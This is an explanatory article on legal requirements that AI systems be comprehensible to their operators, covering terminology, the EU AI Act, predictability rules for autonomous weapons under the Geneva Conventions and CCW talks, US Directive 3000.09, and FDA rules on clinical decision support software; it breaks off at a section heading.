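# Legal requirements that AI systems remain comprehensible to the humans operating them

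## What it means for an operator to understand an AI system

Comprehensibility requirements are legal duties meant to ensure that the people working with an AI system understand it well enough for the job. They developed separately in several fields, and their wording differs. Military commanders must be able to anticipate the effects of the weapons they use. In the United States, the regulation of medical software depends partly on whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, and lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit. The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024 and requires the makers of certain high-risk systems to build them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output.

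The rules that impose these duties share no vocabulary. *Mystery Machines* (2020), a study of military AI by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), noted that it was still ambiguous what makes a system "predictable" or "understandable", and unclear how anyone could measure or enforce a threshold for either. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) also concede a "terminological inconsistency" in the technical field. Below, "operator" means the person who uses or supervises an AI system while it works, such as a nurse, a pilot or a loan officer. The provider is the organisation that develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority.

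### Three sources of opacity

Most of the difficulty comes from neural networks, the technique behind current language models and image classifiers. A network is a very long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f, so its output for inputs x₁ to xₙ is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Engineers choose the number of units and how they connect, but a training procedure sets the weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's output with the desired output on one example after another, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

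A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody wrote into it a rule such as "if the patient's lactate is rising, raise the alarm". If the network computes something similar, the computation is spread across many weights, most of which also take part in unrelated computations. Its makers can print every weight and repeat every multiplication and still lack an account of the process that a person could check. ISO/IEC (2025) make the same point in a March draft of their specification. By its definition, a model has intrinsic interpretability only if it holds its decision process in an intelligible form, which a structure of millions of parameters usually does not. A short decision tree or a scorecard that adds up points usually qualifies.

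People also call a system a "black box" when its workings are secret or when they lack the training to understand them. A credit bureau may keep secret a points table that any clerk could follow. A dosing formula printed in a medical journal is open to everyone, but most patients cannot understand it. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished these two sources of opacity from a third, models that even their makers cannot follow. The distinction matters for law because each source calls for a different remedy. Publication ends secrecy and teaching helps with missing expertise, but neither does much about a model that is too complicated to follow. In that case, the provider has to choose a simpler model, or researchers have to find ways of interpreting the complicated one. The ISO/IEC draft divides "black box" along similar lines into "closed box", for a system whose outputs are all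 that an outsider can obtain, and "opaque box", for one that lacks intrinsic interpretability, though a product can easily be both.

### Five terms that people confuse

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Transparency | the availability of information about a system, whether or not anyone understands it |
| Predictability | the degree to which a person can say beforehand what a system will do in stated conditions |
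| Explanation | an account of why a system produced a particular output |
| Interpretability | the degree to which a person can follow how a model computes its outputs; also the research field that studies this |
| Comprehensibility | the property of a system that lets a given operator understand it well enough for a given task |

An operator can predict an AI system's outputs without knowing how it produces them. Suppose a worker in a packing plant operates a sorting machine that uses a camera and a neural network she cannot inspect. After a month she can tell in advance which apples the machine will reject, though she doesn't know how it detects bruises and it has never displayed a reason. Being able to predict the results may be all she needs, at least until a new variety of apple arrives and her experience no longer applies.

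Some developers release a language model's weights, code and training data for anyone to inspect. This makes the model almost completely transparent, but people who inspect it still cannot follow how the weights turn a question into an answer.

A chess engine's moves can be explained and still be unpredictable. After each move, the engine can display the continuation it calculated, and a decent amateur who studies that line will see why the move was good. The amateur still cannot predict the next move, because anyone who could do so reliably would play as well as the engine. The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes local explanations, which describe how a model arrived at a single output, from global explanations, which describe how it arrives at outputs in general. A person can collect many local explanations without obtaining a global one, and prediction relies mainly on the global kind.

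The word "explanation" is also ambiguous. In the same draft, ISO/IEC distinguish a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision whether or not those grounds caused it. They accept both as explanations. A bank could therefore justify a refusal by citing the applicant's debts even if the model had reacted to the postcode. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reports the real cause, and a legal text that asks only for "an explanation" does not specify how faithful it must be.

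Unlike the other properties in the table, comprehensibility describes a relation between a system, a person and a task. The published ISO/IEC specification comes close to it with "explainability", a property "that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for a system's behaviour. This definition usefully specifies an audience, but its restriction to reasons is narrower than some laws require, since the worker in the packing plant understands her machine well enough without knowing the reasons for what it does. A loan officer who has to tell an applicant why the bank refused a loan does need reasons, and a perfect record of predicting refusals would not help with that task.

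Other bodies define these terms differently. In its risk framework, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US standards agency NIST uses transparency for "what happened" in a system, explainability for "how" it made a decision, and interpretability for "why", including what the output means to the user. Under these definitions, a system can be interpretable even if nobody can follow its computation. In military debates, transparency is often the umbrella term. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability among the dimensions of transparency.

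### Who needs to understand

Suppose a hospital buys a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The nurse is the operator, and she needs to know within about a minute whether to call a doctor about an alarm. The hospital is the deployer, and it needs to know whether the system works on patients like its own and where it tends to fail. The patient is an affected person, meaning that other people use the system's output about them, and may want to know afterwards why there was no alarm. A regulator needs to be able to check the provider's claims against evidence. One document is unlikely to serve all of them, because a regulator needs details such as error rates by age group, which are of little use to a nurse responding to an alarm.

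The difference between operators and affected people is easy to miss because both may ask for "an explanation". Article 36, a campaign group that works on weapons law, distinguishes the two in *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, observing that civilian law has imposed explicability both as a requirement on the system and as part of the response to people harmed by automated data processing. An explanation given to an injured person months later may be excellent without having helped the operator at the time.

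The EU AI Act's definition of "operator" can also mislead readers. Article 3(8), as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines an operator as "a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor". This includes the nurse's hospital and a wholesaler that has never used the system, but not the nurse herself. The July 2026 consolidated text, reproduced in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, keeps this definition and brings affected persons within the Act's scope without making them operators. RTR, the Austrian regulator, states in *Actors* that "users" and "affected persons" are not actors in the Act's sense.

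According to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), the wide definition of "operator" allows common provisions for everyone in the supply chain while specific duties vary by role. Under Recital 83 of the Act, one company may hold several roles at once and then owes the duties of each. A doctor in private practice who uses a diagnostic system could be both the deployer and the person at the screen, since the definition of deployer includes natural persons. Most employees who use an AI system at work are not its deployers, and the Act's "obligations for operators" fall on the employer or the supplier.

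### Five questions for any duty

Any duty of comprehensibility, whatever its wording, has to settle five points before anyone can apply it.

1. Who must understand? A duty may name the operator, the deployer, the affected person or an authority, and it may assume a specialist or a newcomer.
2. What must they understand? The object might be the system's purpose and limits, its usual behaviour, the reasons for one output, or the computation itself.
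3. How well? Some level has to count as enough, and the level depends on the task. Knowing that an alarm is often wrong is a start. Knowing which alarms are wrong is a good deal harder.
4. At what moment? A buyer has months and an investigator has weeks. An operator may have seconds, and an explanation that takes ten minutes to read comes too late.
5. How does anyone prove it? The evidence could be a manual, a certificate of attendance, a test of the operator, or a record of decisions made with the system.

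The last question is the one drafters most often leave out. It is also where people can mistake measures of the system for measures of the operator. For example, the ISO/IEC draft defines "behavioural accuracy" as the match between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the decisions the system actually makes. A high score means that the explanation is a good guide to the system, but only a test with nurses would show whether a tired nurse can use it.

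The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of July 2026, replaced Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which covers AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate systems on their behalf. The Act defines AI literacy loosely, as the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of their risks, and does not mention the reasons for any output. The new article states that nobody has to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual", and it does not say when operators must have this understanding. Since a company only has to take measures, it can presumably prove compliance by pointing to them, for example to a course and a list of who attended.

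### Rules and standards

A legislature can impose a duty as a rule or a standard. A rule attaches a fixed result to stated facts. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of the American speed limit of 65 miles per hour, under which only the driver's speed determines whether they have broken the law. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves a court or an authority to decide afterwards, based on the circumstances, whether someone has complied.

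*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that the essential difference between the two is that a rule gets its content before people act and a standard gets it afterward. Rules therefore take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and apply because everyone concerned has to estimate what the standard will turn out to mean. If the same conduct comes up thousands of times, writing a rule once takes less work overall. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since both rules and standards can be simple or complex.

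A duty of comprehensibility can be written as a standard or as a rule. "Operators must sufficiently understand the system" is a standard. A rule might require each operator to correctly predict the system's output on 45 of 50 new cases before working with it alone. That rule would be easy to enforce, but it could pass an operator who gets 45 routine cases right and fails the five where a mistake is fatal, while excluding an experienced colleague who scores 44. The threshold would also make little sense for a different product. Because systems vary so much, a general law will probably have to use standards and leave rules to particular sectors or to technical documents.

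That is roughly the European method, though its terminology is confusing. A "harmonised standard" is a technical document written by a standards body. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited it, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. In Kaplow's terms it functions as a rule, not a standard, because it gives a broad legal requirement content in advance. Without it, companies have to guess how to meet the requirement. In 2026 the EU legislature cited the late preparation of these documents as one reason why complying with the AI Act had been more burdensome than expected.

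### Disclosing, designing, training and achieving a result

Duties also differ in what they require, and a duty to disclose requires a company to hand over information. Under the amended Article 25 of the AI Act, when another company takes over the role of provider, for instance by turning a product into a high-risk system, the original provider must generally inform the new one of "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider complies by delivering the information, even if nobody reads it. Such duties reduce secrecy and are fairly easy to check, since an inspector can ask for the document.

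A duty to design comprehensible systems applies to the product itself. The organisation Article 36 argues for such a duty in the case of weapons: a legal requirement of explicability would "prohibit certain forms of system functioning" and give those who review new weapons a standard to test against. This duty addresses opacity inside the model, but it may rule out the system that performs best. An inspector needs access to the system and an agreed way of examining it.

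Training duties, such as the current Article 4, concern people. The older version aimed at a sufficient level of literacy, but required only best efforts. The European Union explains the change in the recitals to the amendment, saying that such a strict obligation did not suit all types of providers and deployers and was a particular burden on smaller companies. Training can supply missing expertise, but it cannot teach an operator what the provider has kept secret or what nobody knows.

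Under a duty of result, a company is in breach if the operator does not understand the system, however good the company's manual and courses are. This duty comes closest to what most people expect a comprehensibility requirement to mean, and it covers all three sources of opacity. It is also the hardest to impose fairly, because a provider cannot choose who operates the system, a deployer cannot see inside the model, and operators differ in ability and in how readily they defer to a machine. To enforce it, an authority would have to test operators as they use the system, against a written pass mark.

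## Predictability in the law of autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can find and attack a target by itself once activated. No treaty in force deals specifically with such weapons, so general law applies, above all the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Several of the Protocol's rules are impossible to follow without predicting what a weapon will do, although the Protocol does not require anyone to understand the weapon.

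### Why an attacker needs a forecast

Article 51(4) of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks by any means whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. A germ weapon is an example, since whoever releases it cannot confine the disease to enemy soldiers. To limit a weapon's effects, an attacker has to know roughly how far they could reach.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. They must also call off the plan if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. That comparison requires an estimate of both, so a commander who has no idea how many civilians an attack may kill cannot make it.

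Autonomy also makes verification harder. A pilot who drops a guided bomb aims at a particular building. The commander of an autonomous weapon approves a description, such as "vehicles that emit this radar signal", and the machine later finds objects that fit it. Checking the description is of little use unless the commander also knows which objects the machine will match to it.

Article 36 raises the same problem years earlier. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. To do this, its reviewers need evidence of how the weapon performs in the conditions where soldiers will use it.

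Under all of these rules, a forecast with known odds is enough. A gunner cannot predict where the next shell will land, but firing tables give the spread of a hundred shells, and a commander can use them to decide whether a village is too close to the target. The Protocol does not specify how reliable the forecast must be, and its main terms, "feasible" and "expected", leave that to the judgement of the people involved.

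Existing law therefore requires an attacker to predict a weapon's effects. These articles do not require a commander to know how the weapon computes its decisions, any more than the worker in the packing plant has to know how her machine detects bruises.

### Predictable behaviour with unpredictable effects

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it detects a target, then dives into it. Suppose one model attacks air-defence radars by comparing the signals it receives with a stored library. Its behaviour is easy to predict because its engineers can say whether it will attack in response to any given signal. A commander launches it at noon over a large district, with fuel for six hours. At four o'clock, an enemy crew switches on a radar that it has just parked beside a clinic. The munition attacks the radar, as its manual describes, and kills patients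 in the clinic.

The commander understood the weapon, but the commander's knowledge of the district went out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that something important changes around any given site at random moments, once every ten hours on average. The probability that the commander's information about a site is still correct t hours after launch is then e^(−t/10), which is 95% after half an hour and 55% after six hours. A larger district has more sites to track, so the chance that something has changed somewhere is higher. A shorter flight, a smaller area, or a radio link through which an operator could call off the attack would help, but no explanation of the munition's software would.

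A weapon's effects can also be foreseeable when its individual decisions are not. For example, a warship might defend itself with a gun that uses a neural network to decide which incoming missile to shoot first. Nobody on board can predict the order, but the gun's effects are still easy to foresee if the ship is far out at sea, no civilian vessel or aircraft is in range, and the gun is on for ten minutes.

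A munition that recognises tanks with a camera and a neural network is harder to defend legally because its makers cannot list every tractor it would mistake for a tank in bad light. Its behaviour is therefore uncertain, and its effects are even less certain over a farming district. A commander might still be able to use it lawfully in an empty desert containing only one armoured column.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the law of war, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The paper contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank stays a military object while the munition is in the air, so under this restriction a prediction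 that the target is military would hold for longer. The restriction would not protect civilians near the target, such as patients in a clinic next to a radar.

### The draft of December 2025

States have discussed new rules for these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Several provisions of the group's draft of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025), come close to requiring comprehensibility.

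The strictest rule bans the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. "Limited" comes from Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, and "anticipated" makes explicit that an attacker must be able to foresee a weapon's effects in order to limit them. Because the ban refers to the circumstances of use, it applies to particular attacks rather than to the weapon itself. The same munition could be lawful to use for half an hour over the desert but unlawful to use for six hours over a town.

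The draft also lists measures that states "should" take so that those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. These include limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The Group's 2023 report had already covered such limits and operator training, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A commander can set all these limits without knowing how the weapon computes its decisions.

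Under another provision of the draft, states should ensure that a system's capabilities and limitations, and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, "are understood". They should do this through testing and evaluation, and through guidance, training and instructions for the chain of command and the operators. The provision does not specify who must understand the system, although the reference to training suggests commanders and operators. Elsewhere the draft recommends "understandable human-machine interfaces" and measures against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. It places the interfaces under responsibility and accountability, and does not specify who must find them understandable or how a state would show that they are.

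Finally, states should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. Mission parameters are settings such as the target type, the area and the time limit. The commander's forecast covers a weapon with particular settings, so it no longer applies if the munition widens its search area in flight. The word "significantly" is difficult to apply. A munition that lowers its confidence threshold for attacking from 95% to 90% has kept its target type, area and time limit, but it will hit more wrong targets.

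### What changed by September 2026

The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Several changes from the December draft affect how much anyone has to understand.

An amendment changed the December wording from "are understood" to "can be understood". According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that an understanding "is difficult to ensure", and that the paragraph would instead ensure that the matter could be understood. When he presented the adopted report a week later, as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records, he described its measures against risk as resting on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these systems "can be understood". A state whose operators did not understand their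 weapons would have fallen short of the December wording, but the new wording requires only that they could have understood them. The EU had made a similar retreat in July, when it stopped short of guaranteeing any individual's level of AI literacy.

The rule on mission parameters probably survived in a slightly different form. The 3 September draft by In den Bosch used "material" throughout because he found words like "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous, though "material" does not seem much clearer. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the afternoon of the adoption that it read paragraph 36(d) as not precluding autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate also seems to have survived, since it was paragraph 32 of the July draft and Türkiye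 still counted paragraph 32 among the provisions worded with "must".

The definition of the weapon also changed. The December draft described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, while paragraph 25 of the adopted report refers to components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target. In den Bosch maintained that the meaning was the same. The lawyer Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a network of sensors and launchers, the sensor that finds the target and the launcher that fires may differ from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to determine in advance which combination forms the weapon. If Sari is right, a reviewer or commander may have to forecast a system's effects without knowing which parts it will include. Sari adds that equipment that is not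 a weapon might need an Article 36 review merely because it could feed data to one.

According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch also recorded an understanding that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. If the personnel name only a class of objects and the system chooses within it, the system still falls within the definition. This distinction closely matches the problem of the radar munition, because a commander who names a class does not know which object the weapon will hit.

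### The lost words on predictability

The December draft did not contain the word "predictable". In *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, Acheson (2026) reported that some participants at an online consultation on 28 January objected that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also asked for this language to be restored, arguing that people need these properties and explainability to adequately understand a system's effects.

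The words returned in paragraph 39(c) of the July draft, which, as the ICRC described it, required the operation and functioning of the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch later proposed deleting "adequate" as ambiguous and requiring the weapons' effects to be predictable as well as their operation. In the example above, his proposal would extend the paragraph to cover the effects on the patients in the clinic as well as the munition's choice of radar.

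On 3 September he acknowledged that some delegations did not believe the paragraph's terms were agreed under the law of war or had a shared interpretation. He added clarifications and kept the paragraph. The text the Group adopted a day later contains none of the four requirements, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The following week, Austria complained that the Group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute".

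There was a good argument against the wording, because it grouped terms that differ in both technical meaning and legal basis. Australia accepted that "predictable" and "explainable" were important to a number of delegations, but its delegate observed, according to a United Nations transcript, that such terms have separate technical meanings. The requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable follows from Articles 51 and 57. Explainability does not, since a commander can comply with both articles without knowing why the weapon selects one radar over another. An explanation of that choice is mostly useful to an investigator after something has gone wrong. The wording's supporters put all four terms in one paragraph, which allowed doubts about explainability to count against predictability as well.

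Losing the requirement that the weapon itself be predictable and reliable matters less for commanders than it seems to, provided the ban in paragraph 32 stands, because they still may not use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate. The loss matters more for developers, who would have had to meet that requirement before the weapon reached a commander.

### What the states want

Nearly everyone in Geneva agrees that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. They disagree about whether it is specific enough.

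Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and holds that each state should decide on the forms and methods of human control. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted the September report on the understanding that every "must", as applied to a given state, reflects only that state's existing obligations. It added that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, and that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. The United States, also outside the Protocol, told the Group on 3 September that the remaining work was technical and consisted of stating legal principles correctly and clearly marking whatever was not law. That position is consistent with the removal of the predictability paragraph, but does not prove who requested the removal. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions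 on Military Use of AI* reports a broader reluctance, with the US voting against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024.

Austria wants a binding protocol. It warned of a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" and argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing. The ICRC considered the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted additions, above all a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. By 4 September, more than 70 states supported negotiating on the basis of the Group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

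Russia and Türkiye prefer what legal theorists call a standard, whose content each state fills in. Austria and the ICRC want an international text to define more of that content in advance. If each state defines "anticipated" for its own forces, two armies can use the same munition in the same way and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is lawful.

The treaty's Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November, was supposed to decide on next steps. On 18 November, the ICRC warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. Seven states, including Austria, had proposed launching negotiations, but on 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

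In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Løvold blames both countries in the headline but describes only Russian objections from that night. The agreement leaves open whether the eventual instrument will bind anyone. For now, the binding rules on predictability are those of 1977, for the states that accepted them, and whatever customary law binds the rest.

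### Directive 3000.09

The United States has detailed rules in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The Directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 edition also calls for technologies and data sources to be transparent to relevant personnel, who should be able to audit and explain them.

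These provisions come closer to requiring operator comprehensibility than anything in the Geneva text, because the one on interfaces specifically concerns trained operators. The one on explanation is less specific. Its "relevant personnel" could be the engineers who maintain the model, in which case the Pentagon could comply even if operators understood only what was on the screen.

The Directive also limits effects directly by requiring a system that cannot complete an engagement as intended to break it off or seek further input from the operator (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The radar munition would therefore have to return or self-destruct when its time ran out. This requirement would not have helped at four o'clock, because the clinic was inside the area and the munition had two hours left.

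The Directive is an internal policy, so the department can change it or waive parts of it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Congress requires the department to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, with reasons, and has more recently required it to notify Congress of waivers. The Secretary must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

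### How much testing can show

The Directive and the December draft both rely on testing for the forecast. Simple arithmetic shows roughly how much testing that takes.

Suppose a weapon fails with probability p each time, independently of the other times. A failure might mean attacking something outside the approved description. The probability of n trials without a single failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

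(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 100 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a force that launches 5,000 munitions would have five failures on average.

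The bound holds only for the conditions in which the trials were run. Three thousand runs without a failure in a dry desert in daylight do not establish it for snow, smoke or a town. If a tester distinguishes three terrains, four kinds of weather and five kinds of decoy, there are 60 combinations, and meeting the same bound in each would take 180,000 trials. An enemy will also look for conditions outside those 60. The Directive requires testing against adversaries who adapt, but a tester can include only the countermeasures that somebody has thought of.

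Few armies can afford thousands of live trials, so most of the runs have to be simulations. The December draft included "realistic simulations", and Australia later asked the Group to restore the word "realistic" after a revision removed it. Stop Killer Robots warned that simulations can indicate the behaviour only of simpler, deterministic systems. That is probably too broad, since a simulation can reveal failures in any kind of system. But a clean record in simulation is weaker evidence than one in live trials, because the 3/n bound then applies to the weapon's failure rate in the simulator, and someone still has to show that the simulator resembles the battlefield.

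The Congressional Research Service notes that the Directive requires a system to be tested and evaluated again after changes to its operating state, for example through machine learning. This makes statistical sense because the 3,000 clean trials tested the old version. A weapon with weekly software updates may therefore never build up a record that supports a low bound, unless its developers can show that the updates did not change the relevant behaviour.

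All these trials measure behaviour. The radar munition would pass every one because it attacks only radars. A commander can learn from testing how often the weapon will depart from its description, but still has to find out what is beside the target.

### Who answers, and to whom

The five questions from the previous section have partial answers in each of these texts.

| Question | Additional Protocol I | December 2025 draft | Directive 3000.09 |
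|---|---|---|---|
| Who must understand? | Those who plan or decide on an attack, and the state that reviews the weapon | Those responsible for use, the chain of command and operators | Trained operators for the interface, "relevant personnel" for the technology |
| What? | Whether the target is military, and the expected civilian harm | Capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects | System status and controls, and the technology and its data sources |
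| How well? | As far as is feasible | "Adequately" | "Readily", for the interface |
| When? | At the weapons review, before the attack, and during it while someone can still stop it | Before deployment and throughout the weapon's life | At senior reviews before development and fielding, and in operation |
| What proof? | The state's own weapons review | Testing, training and legal review | Testing and senior review |

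None of them sets a numerical standard for how well an operator must be able to predict what the weapon will do, or requires a test of whether a given operator can.

The table also shows little outside enforcement. A state carries out its own Article 36 review, and the Protocol does not oblige it to publish the result. The December draft encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrecy. No international inspector can demand a munition's test records, and Türkiye's statement on source code and training data suggests that some states would resist such inspections. In the United States, senior officials of the department that wants the weapon review it. Congress receives their reports and could cut off funding, but it does not examine individual systems as a product regulator would.

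Courts can act after an attack, but a commander's poor understanding of the weapon may be a defence. Under Article 85 of the Protocol, launching an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach, which states must prosecute, if the attacker knew that it would cause excessive civilian harm. A commander who did not understand the weapon can truthfully say that they did not know. The state may still owe compensation under Article 91.

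## Independent review in medical software regulation

American law gives developers of medical software a choice, whereas the law of war obliges every attacker to foresee a weapon's effects. If a clinician can check the basis of the software's recommendations, the developer may be able to sell it without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates medical devices. Otherwise, the developer can still sell it as a device, with evidence that it is safe and works.

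### An exemption with four conditions

The choice goes back to the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which narrowed the legal definition of a medical device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act now excludes some "clinical decision support", software that helps people decide about diagnosis, treatment or prevention. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list the four conditions for the exclusion:

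1. The software is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or sensor, or a pattern of such signals.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

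As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the FDA calls software that meets all four conditions "non-device" and regulates the rest.

The fourth condition concerns the developer's intention. Nobody has to show that clinicians actually review anything, and the software does not become a device if a doctor accepts every recommendation unread. The developer decides without prior permission whether the exemption applies, though the FDA may disagree later. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, there is a further safeguard: the health secretary can, after notice and a comment period, withdraw the exemption from a function that would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

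Much medical AI fails an earlier condition, so the fourth does not affect its status. Software that looks for tumours in a scan, for example, fails the first condition and is a device even if its explanations are perfect. Comprehensibility is required only for exemption from device regulation, so a company may still sell software as a device when nobody can follow its neural network, if it can show that the network performs well.

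### What the developer should disclose

For the fourth condition, the FDA's guidance recommends four disclosures. The guidance does not bind developers, who may use any other approach that lets a clinician review the basis of a recommendation.

The developer should state the software's purpose, which professionals should use it and for which patients. It should list the medical information the software needs and explain plainly how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be. The developer should also describe how it developed and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data (so that clinicians can judge whether the patients it came from resemble their own) and the results of clinical studies, including any groups in which performance varies or remains untested. The software's output should include relevant facts about the individual patient and flag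 what is unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value. This patient-specific information has to come with each recommendation, while a manual can contain the other disclosures.

The FDA asks for this background even when the software is proprietary, so developers cannot withhold it as a trade secret. The guidance also recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first, rather than simply handing over everything, to avoid overloading the clinician.

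Two of the FDA's examples show how disclosure can determine whether software is regulated as a device. Both programs, which could run on nearly identical code, rank authorised treatments by searching a database of clinical studies using the patient's diagnosis and demographics. The cancer program is exempt from device regulation because it gives the clinician the full study reports, explains how the developer selected the studies, and marks the ones that most closely match the patient. The depression program is a device because it neither provides the full reports nor marks the closest matches.

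The guidance adds that "in some cases" developers may need usability testing to find out whether their approach works. It does not specify the cases, the number of participants or what counts as a pass. A developer could probably claim the exemption without watching a clinician read the disclosures.

### What counts as the basis

The guidance lists "AI/ML techniques" as an example of a general approach, alongside meta-analysis and expert panels. A clinician learns almost nothing from that label alone. If a program ranks drug A above drug B for a 70-year-old with kidney disease, knowing that it used machine learning doesn't explain the ranking, because the same label would apply if the program had ranked drug B first.

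The FDA evidently wants more than this. In another of its examples, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and summarises its performance. The program is still a device, because the clinician cannot tell which information it takes from the patient's record, whether the developer kept the validation data independent of the development data, or which "key variables" influenced the recommendation. A list of key variables is a local explanation in ISO/IEC's terms, because it concerns a single output. The guidance does not specify how faithful the list must be, or how a developer should show that those variables drove the result.

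The word "basis" could mean the evidence that supports a recommendation or the process that produced it. For a program that follows a published guideline, these are the same. In one example of exempt software, the program lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease and describes how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria. A kidney specialist can repeat the match by hand using the guideline.

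A neural network trained on 100,000 records has no such text to open. The specialist can still compare its suggestion with a guideline, which is a useful check but does not show whether the suggestion depended on the patient's kidney function or the name of the clinic. This check may be enough if "basis" means supporting evidence, which ISO/IEC would call a justification. Most of the FDA's examples fit that reading better.

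The guidance gives three detailed examples of software that passes the fourth condition, and none involves a model with hundreds of inputs. The one closest to machine learning uses the age and daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up. It compares the patient with similar people in a database and points out days with missing step counts. This is an easy case because a doctor can judge two inputs by eye.

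### Urgent decisions

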